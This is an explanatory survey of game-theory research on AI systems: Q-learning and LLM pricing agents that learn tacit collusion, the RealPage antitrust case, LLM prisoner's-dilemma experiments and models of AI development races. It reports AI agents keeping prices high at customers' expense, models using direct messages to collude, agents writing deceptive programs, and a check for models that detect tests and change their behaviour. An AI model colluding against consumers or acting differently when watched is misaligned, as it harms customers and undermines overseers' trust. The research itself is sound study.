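Economists study Q-learning mainly because firms increasingly let software set their prices. Firms that sell similar goods are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means undercutting the other firm. Each can usually see what the other charges, and if each expects the other to answer a price cut with another, both may keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

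*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market of this kind, in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The table shows what each firm earns at these two prices if there are 100 potential customers.

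| Row's profit, Column's profit | Column charges 1.92 | Column charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row charges 1.92** | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Row charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

A firm that can choose any price does best against a rival charging 1.92 by undercutting it at about 1.66, which earns 41.2. With 41.2 as the temptation payoff, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price when δ is at least about 0.4.

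Cooperation between the firms harms their customers. When both charge 1.92 instead of 1.47, the number of customers who buy falls from 94 to 73. The firms together gain about 23, while customers lose about 39, counting both those who pay more and those who no longer buy. Society is therefore better off in this case if both firms keep defecting. Patience, accurate monitoring and quick retaliation help sellers raise prices just as they help other players cooperate.

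### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning algorithms set the prices. Each chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period. It therefore had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The algorithms started by pricing at random and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation.

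They measured the results by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Depending on the combination, the average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the combination that the researchers examined most closely it was 0.85, or a profit of about 32 per firm in the units of the table. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they had no way of communicating except through their prices.

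To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Afterwards, both went back to the strategies they had learned. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

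When the forced cut was small, both algorithms charged even less in the following period. If prices had just been drifting back to their usual level, they would have risen immediately, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the further drop as a punishment. No algorithm learned grim trigger. Under that strategy, the algorithms' frequent random experiments would soon have set off a permanent price war.

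Collusion became harder with more firms, as theory predicts, but the profit gain was still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, though some later experiments found more collusion in groups of three or four.

### Slow learning and failed learning

At the midpoint of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. The researchers argue that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them. Such training might not help much with collusion, however. When the researchers gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, though it then recovered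 most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

The simulated market was also simple, and both firms used the same kind of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature at a time and found that the profit gain usually shrank without disappearing. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, the gain was 0.70. Collusion weakened most when an additional firm entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 0.60, and punishments were often too mild to make undercutting unprofitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices changed substantially when they gave Q-learning algorithms the information that lower prices increase sales.

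A more basic objection is that the algorithms may charge high prices only because they haven't discovered that undercutting is more profitable. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output, which raises prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such firms can't punish rivals or be deterred by the threat of punishment, so they must have failed to learn what was best for them.

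Calvano and colleagues ran similar checks and got the opposite result. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 0.16, and algorithms without memory also earned little extra. The limited choice of prices alone could account for a gain of about 0.12. In roughly half of the sessions in their main combination, each algorithm's strategy was a best reply to the other's, and on average the algorithms missed only 0.2 per cent of the profit they could have earned. The algorithms very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

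The forced price cuts are good evidence that these algorithms had learned to punish. Other algorithms may not learn to, since many of those in Kasberger and colleagues' simulations cooperated without effective punishments. High prices alone therefore can't show whether a pair of algorithms is colluding or has just learned badly.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need long training in each new market, because their developers have already trained them on enormous amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had simulated. In each of 300 periods, each model received its production cost, the most any customer would pay, and data from the last 100 periods on both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It could also leave notes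 for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, describe how demand worked or reveal that the competitor was a computer program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated the importance of profit and told the model to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level. With the profit-focused wording, prices were considerably higher, sometimes even above 1.92, and profits were close to those of a monopolist.

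The wording seems to have changed what the models focused on. The extra information about sales doesn't explain the difference, because models given the profit-focused wording answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales.

The table compares later tests with the two benchmarks. The averages cover the last 50 periods.

| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
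|---|---|---|
| **Competitive benchmark** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting wording** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer earlier profit** | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| **GPT-5.2, profit-focused wording** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **Monopoly benchmark** | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Prices barely changed when the models were told to prefer earlier profit, although this should have worked like a lower δ and made collusion harder, as it did in an experiment with people. Price wars also appeared in the models' plans 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future led the models to reason about it more.

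GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, reasons much better than GPT-4 but still charged well above the competitive price. In a 2025 follow-up, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. They also report that when Andon Labs gave models ways to communicate directly, the models used them to collude.

### Fear of price wars

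The models' notes suggest why they kept prices high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, Fish and colleagues tested whether these plans affected prices. They went back to an early period of a run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the content of the plans must have mattered.

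The models also retaliated mildly against price cuts. When a competitor cut its price by 0.10, a model with the profit-focused wording typically cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period, then gradually returned to its earlier price. With the undercutting wording, the response was only a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, but such a weak response would not deter a well-informed competitor. In the market described above, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period would gain about 7.4 and lose only about 2.6 to this retaliation.

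The models seem, then, to have kept prices high because they predicted price wars that their competitor would not have started. A seller with a more aggressive model might exploit this. When a firm using the undercutting wording competed against one using the profit-focused wording, it charged less and earned more.

Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu that found a similar pattern among human managers. Managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with weaker skills overestimated the gains from undercutting, got into more price wars and earned less. This fits the experiments in which students with higher test scores learned to cooperate more, although cooperation between managers makes customers pay higher prices.

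Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that there is little public data on language models used for pricing because firms began using them only recently, and that most experiments pair identical or nearly identical models in very simple markets. Competing firms are likely to use different models, instructions and information, which could make it harder for them to settle on high prices.

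### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns an older kind of pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it adjusted its prices. Most of these changes occurred around 2017.

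Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could be misleading, since stations may have adopted it when they expected their margins to change anyway. The researchers therefore relied on decisions that each brand's headquarters made for the whole brand, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one particular station.

The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors reports the following effects on stations' margins (price minus costs).

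| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| **Stations without a local competitor** | No increase |
| **Stations with local competitors** | Up 9% |
| **Two stations, one adopts** | No change |
| **Two stations, both adopt** | Up 28% |

Margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. If it had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

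This doesn't prove that the algorithms learned to punish price cuts. The researchers observed prices but not the software's rules, and they couldn't force a station to cut its price to see how its competitor responded. A programmer might have written a rule to match competitors' prices quickly, which could discourage undercutting without any learning. Competing stations might also have bought software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that such a supplier acts as the hub of a cartel, with its customers as the spokes. The estimates also depend on how accurately the researchers identified adopters, and on the assumption that headquarters' decisions affected margins only through the software.

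### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law typically targets agreements between competitors rather than high prices themselves. In the United States, the main provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Two firms that independently decide not to undercut each other have made no agreement. Calvano and colleagues say authorities have tolerated tacit collusion because they believed that people could rarely achieve it and because a suitable remedy is hard to find. Although a court can order firms to stop meeting in secret, it can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

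Pricing algorithms make antitrust enforcement harder because a firm may not know what strategy its own software has learned. Fish and colleagues give the example of a merchant who asks a language model whether it will collude, is told that it won't, and uses it in good faith. Regulating the instructions firms give these models would also be difficult, since the wording that produced the highest prices in their experiment looks harmless. Even so, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

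The authorities can also test software in ways they can't test human managers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm, force a price cut in a simulation of the firm's market, and observe whether the algorithm punishes the cut.

### The RealPage case and state laws

The most prominent American case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that landlords used the software, and confidential information about one another, to coordinate their rents. The two sides settled in November 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement prohibits RealPage from using competitively sensitive information in software that sets rents. RealPage must also stop collecting such information through market surveys and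 accept a court-appointed monitor. Mondaq reports that these terms last seven years but may end after four. RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage argued that this settlement left nothing to decide in the states' claims, but a group of states disputed that in September. In a separate case, a federal court approved a settlement fund of about $360 million for renters, paid by RealPage and other defendants (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the settlements did not establish whether the software broke the law.

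The remedy works by making monitoring less accurate. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, one of the landlords in the case, bars it from using software that relies on other landlords' nonpublic data, such as their actual rents and vacancies, and from agreeing with competitors to use a particular product. Greystar may still use software that considers publicly advertised rents. The algorithms in both sets of simulations reached high prices while observing nothing about their competitor except its price, so a ban on sharing confidential data would not have stopped them.

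Some states have passed broader laws. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several property owners. A California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to pricing algorithms in any industry if two or more parties use them and they draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case without first presenting facts that tend to rule out independent action. To win, they must still prove conspiracy or coercion, and firms whose algorithms independently learn to avoid price wars have not conspired or coerced anyone.

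## Experiments with language models

Researchers have also had language models play the prisoner's dilemma itself, where their choices are easier to compare with theory than in pricing experiments. In each round, a program sends the model a prompt that states the rules and payoffs, lists both players' past choices and asks for the next one. The other player may be a different model, a copy of the same model or a fixed strategy such as tit for tat. Many researchers label the actions with neutral letters, such as J and F, because words like "cooperate" and "defect" might suggest an answer.

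The first studies, in 2023, tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Brookins and DeBacker found that the models cooperated more than equilibrium theory predicts. Akata and colleagues developed the prompt format and neutral labels that later experiments copied. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the models could cooperate in a repeated dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection.

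### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against each other, themselves and fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, which are larger and cost more to run, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

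The models behaved similarly in auctions and coordination games but very differently when they could cooperate. Their average cooperation rates across the ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of the results.

| Cooperation rate | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 10 |
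|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Most of the cooperative models reciprocated, much as tit for tat does. They differed most in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 56 to 57 per cent. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

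Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, whereas Gemini 3 Pro builds a reputation and then exploits it, as in the theory of Kreps and colleagues. But a player who copies the other's last move will also cooperate in round 10 if the other cooperated in round 9, even if it doesn't value cooperation. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. Reputation isn't needed to explain Gemini 3 Pro's play either, because cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player.

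Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32 points against either tit for tat or grim trigger. Defecting throughout, which is close to what GPT-5 Nano did, earns only 14. GPT-5 Nano therefore followed the prediction of backward induction most closely and did badly against any opponent that would have reciprocated cooperation. The frontier Claude models always cooperated with a strategy that always cooperates, earning 30 points when they could have earned 50 by defecting. This is better evidence that the Claude models weren't just maximising points.

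### Stable dispositions or particular circumstances

Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities" and attributes them mainly to how each developer trains its models. If so, models from the same developer should behave alike, and each model should behave similarly when the circumstances change.

The four frontier Claude models cooperated at similar rates, between 69 and 71.5 per cent, but Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. Among other developers' models, cooperation rates changed greatly from one generation to the next. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent in version 2.0 to 29 in version 2.5 and 57 in version 3. These trends don't hold for the same developers' larger models. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent in GPT-5.3 to 48 in GPT-5.4,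 while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 36 per cent, cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso also states that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation rates than its size does. The published rates support this only weakly. The developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between the 25 models, but with seven developers, chance would produce about 25 per cent. Dividing the models into the nine frontier models and the other sixteen accounts for 36 per cent, and chance would produce only about 4 per cent. The average cooperation rate was 55 per cent for the frontier models and 30 per cent for the others.

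That difference could be because the two groups faced different opponents. After round 1, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move in 72 per cent of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 50 per cent. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and its own responses to each move had stayed the same, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of these rounds instead of 37, compared with 68 for Opus. Nearly half of the gap may therefore be due to their opponents, although a cooperative model also makes its opponents more cooperative. Opponents can't explain the lowest cooperation rates, because GPT-5 Nano would have cooperated less than 2 per cent of the time even with as much cooperation from its opponents as Opus met.

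One of the four dilemmas sets T at 7, which makes taking turns defecting more profitable than steady cooperation, so how often a model cooperates is a poor measure of its success in that game. Affonso planned to test other wordings and cover stories but did not do so at scale, so it is unclear whether a model would behave the same way in a more realistic setting.

### Dilemmas in safety scenarios

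A benchmark with realistic settings gives very different results for some of the same models. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

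GPT-5.1 also checked whether each scenario fitted its game. As a further test, two people classified 30 of the scenarios and agreed on 26. Each scenario is played only once, so defection is dominant. The table compares cooperation rates in these dilemmas with those in the repeated games.

| | Affonso: repeated games | Cobben and colleagues: single dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 70% | 98% |
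| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69% | 75% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 57% | 18% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56% | 9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 20% | 84% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 6% | 66% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 49% |

The Gemini models cooperated less when there was no future interaction to protect, as theory predicts. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more. The two experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show which difference matters, but it does show that a model's cooperation rate in abstract games may be a poor predictor of how it acts in a realistic scenario. Of the models in the table, only the two Claude models were cooperative in both experiments.

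The benchmark also includes stag hunts, in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. On average, 15 models cooperated in 57 per cent of the stag hunts and 47 per cent of the dilemmas. But five models cooperated more in the dilemmas. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated in 59 per cent of the dilemmas and 31 per cent of the stag hunts. The stories also differed between the games, so these models may have been responding more to the subject of a scenario than to its incentives.

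### Whether more reasoning lowers cooperation

A model that reasons before it answers is more likely to work out that defection is dominant in a single game. In a repeated game, the same ability should help it work out what it would lose by defecting. According to Liu and colleagues, two 2025 studies (Piedrahita and colleagues; Li and Shirado) found that models trained to reason can cooperate less than ordinary ones, because they choose what is best for themselves and harm the group.

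Reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. Affonso tested two models both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 per cent of the time with it and 29 per cent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary V3 model, at 37 per cent compared with 31, although the two also differ in other ways.

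The effect may depend on what the model reasons about. Liu and colleagues had copies of seven openly available models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and to aim for the highest long-term total, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, although in theory extra history cannot hurt a good player, who can ignore it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 21 per cent when it could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed near or above 95 per cent.

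A long history keeps an old defection and the retaliation that followed it in the model's prompt. To test whether these records or the prompt's length reduced cooperation, the researchers replaced the history with an invented one of the same length in which the players had cooperated, and cooperation largely recovered. Cooperation also declined less in many cases when the models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning seems to have made them give more weight to past defections.

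The models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. After training, its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, even though three of the games were not in the training examples. This is evidence that reasoning about the future sustains cooperation, but 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may also have simply learned to cooperate.

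### How one model's view of its opponent changes

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) interrupted a model after every sentence of its reasoning to find out where such reasoning goes wrong. At each point they measured how likely the model was to name each of five strategies as its opponent's, and how likely it was to defect. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small by current standards. It played with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, saw the last ten rounds and was told that the game had a 70 per cent chance of continuing. The table shows how likely it was to choose the best reply before and after reasoning.

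| Opponent | Best reply | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| **Always defects** | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| **Chooses at random** | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate, but defect once it has been triggered | 41% | 88% |
| **Tit for tat** | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperating with almost every opponent. Reasoning made it defect more, which was the right choice against the first three opponents but not against tit for tat. The high score against grim trigger is misleading because the model usually defected early and set off permanent punishment, after which defecting was the best it could do.

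Against tit for tat, the model often identified the opponent correctly and then switched to a wrong answer. In 95 per cent of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong answer, it had earlier judged the right one likely. It reread the history, found old defections and concluded that the opponent was hostile. It then defected and tit for tat retaliated, which made the opponent look even more hostile in the next history. After enough mutual defection, the ten visible rounds fit a constant defector as well as they fit tit for tat. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once, which would have lost it 1 point.

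Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a technique that estimates which words it is likely to produce later. In one round, the technique detected "exploit" about 600 tokens (word fragments) before the model wrote it. In 71 per cent of rounds, it detected words about punishment or retaliation that never appeared in the written reasoning. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's motives from its vocabulary, as Liu and colleagues and Affonso partly do. However, the study tested only one model, against opponents that never adapt, and the prompt called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect".

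### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

High cooperation can also come from a habit that has little to do with the incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with five commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two of the newest models in any of these experiments. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below its target of 120 units, everyone loses what they have left with probability p.

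An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone else pays that much, a player who also pays ends with 20, while one who pays nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore better only if p is above 1/2. When p is 0, paying lowers a player's payoff whatever the others do.

Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also paid when there was no risk. Neutral wording, without phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster", made no difference. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna began to pay little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify the plan with the higher expected payoff but still didn't follow it.

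The models also responded poorly to their partners. When a model played with five scripted players who always paid nothing, the group could not reach the target. When all five always paid 4, the group would reach it without the model's payment. The model's best reply in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. In groups that mixed two models, if the players were each paying exactly an equal share, one player who stopped paying in the last round could make the group miss the target.

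Huynh and colleagues point out that when copies of one model play together, a fixed habit of contributing an equal share looks the same as careful conditional cooperation. Likewise, when two copies cooperate throughout a prisoner's dilemma, their choices don't show whether they are cooperating out of habit or conditionally. To find out, researchers have to change the payoffs or the partner and see whether the model's behavior changes.

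### Messages, mediators and programs

Several researchers have looked for ways to make models cooperate more, although cooperation can also cause harm, as when deployed pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense. The simplest way is to let the models communicate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a stag hunt, with and without the chance to send each other one word beforehand. Cooperation was 0 per cent without the messages and 96.7 per cent with them.

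A credible message is enough to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. They multiplied contributions by either 1.6 or 4.

| | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages | Average payoff without messages | Average payoff with messages |
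|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier of 1.6** | 48% | 71% | 184 | 128 |
| **Multiplier of 4** | 55% | 100% | 458 | 480 |

With the usual equal division among four players, a multiplier of 1.6 returns only 0.4 of each unit to the player who contributed it, so there is a dilemma. With this multiplier, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third, because players who had promised to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. A multiplier of 4 returns the whole unit, so a player loses nothing by contributing and there is no dilemma. Messages worked well only in the games where the players' interests already allowed cooperation.

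Advice can backfire in a similar way. In another part of the experiment, the models first played a series of other games, beginning with three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, a more capable model wrote strategic lessons for the next one. Models that received these lessons earned 27 per cent less in the final public goods game than models with no preparation. Models given generic advice instead, such as to consider the options carefully, earned more than those with no preparation. The models seem to have learned from short games that cooperation fails, and to have applied this lesson to a longer game in which it could have succeeded.

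A mediator, a third party that helps the players reach a better outcome, may be more effective in dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues tried five such changes to their scenarios and report that mediation worked best, with improvements of up to 31 per cent. A contract that penalises defection should work on any player who responds to payoffs. But most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested hardly reacted when the incentives changed, which suggests that developers should test whether a model responds to payoffs.

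Models can also write programs that play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

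In a later experiment, copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play a ten-round dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. After each game, each copy could study the other's program and write a new one, ten times in all. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players gained only moderately from the honest ones.

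Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate an evolving population. The population could settle into only honest players or only deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

These programs used transparency less than those in the theory of program games. They read the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, as the players settled on simple variants of tit for tat. They therefore cooperated mainly by responding to past moves, as in an ordinary repeated game. The result still matters in practice because it shows that models can write cooperative programs without a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate. But tit for tat is well known, and their training data probably included many descriptions of it.

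### Familiar games and imaginary points

In nearly all of these experiments, the model may repeat a lesson about the prisoner's dilemma instead of working out what to do. The game appears in many textbooks, and a model may recognise the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 even if the actions are called J and F. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found terms in their model's internal activity that suggest it recognised an economic game. A realistic scenario makes recognition harder, but the comparison above shows that it can also change a model's choices completely.

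A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than it would in use. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had detected the test and changed their behaviour because of it. It found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search would miss anything a model did not write down.

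The hardest problem is knowing what the points are worth to the model. Students in a laboratory take home money, and a firm that loses a price war loses profit. A model gets nothing for its points and pursues them only as far as its training and instructions lead it to. Since payoffs in game theory stand for whatever a player cares about, a table of points might not put a model in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates with a constant cooperator for 30 points instead of 50 may be reasoning badly or sensibly pursuing something other than points. Deployed agents will usually have an owner who tells them what to pursue, and such instructions can affect how they play. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, adding one sentence about the player's own payoff changed how most of the models played when there was no risk.

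## Models and experiments on races between AI developers

Critics of proposals to pause AI development often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the developers might all be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing at full speed. Whether the race fits this description depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster, how much of the loss would fall on the developers themselves, and how much a developer gains by being ahead.

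Suppose two developers can each race or hold back, and without any danger their payoffs would form a deadlock, with T = 5, P = 4, R = 3 and S = 0. They earn more when both race than when both hold back because racing gives both of them more capable products. Suppose also that a disaster can happen if either of them races, which lowers each developer's expected payoff by d.

| Expected loss d | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
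|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Stag hunt |

The game is a deadlock when d is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 1 and 2, and a stag hunt when d is above 2. Only the developer's own loss counts towards d. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would take 1,000 points from the world but only 10 from each developer, the expected loss to the world is 50 points and d is 0.5. This puts the developers in a deadlock, where neither wants an agreement to slow down. A bigger prize for being ahead widens the range of d that produces a prisoner's dilemma. If T were 7 before the loss instead of 5, the stag hunt would begin only when d exceeded 4.

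Developers may also disagree about the danger. A developer that estimates its own expected loss at 0.5 will race whatever the other does. A rival that estimates its loss at 2.5 would prefer mutual restraint, but if it foresees that the first will race, it will race too, because racing then gives it 1.5 and holding back gives it −2.5.

The best-known early model, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats the race as a single decision about how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing how competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. Because developers decide only once in such a model, none can slow down on condition that its rival does, or speed up again if the rival breaks its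 word.

### Pacing and racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other immediately. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and it then arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means keeping capability level with safety.

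A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

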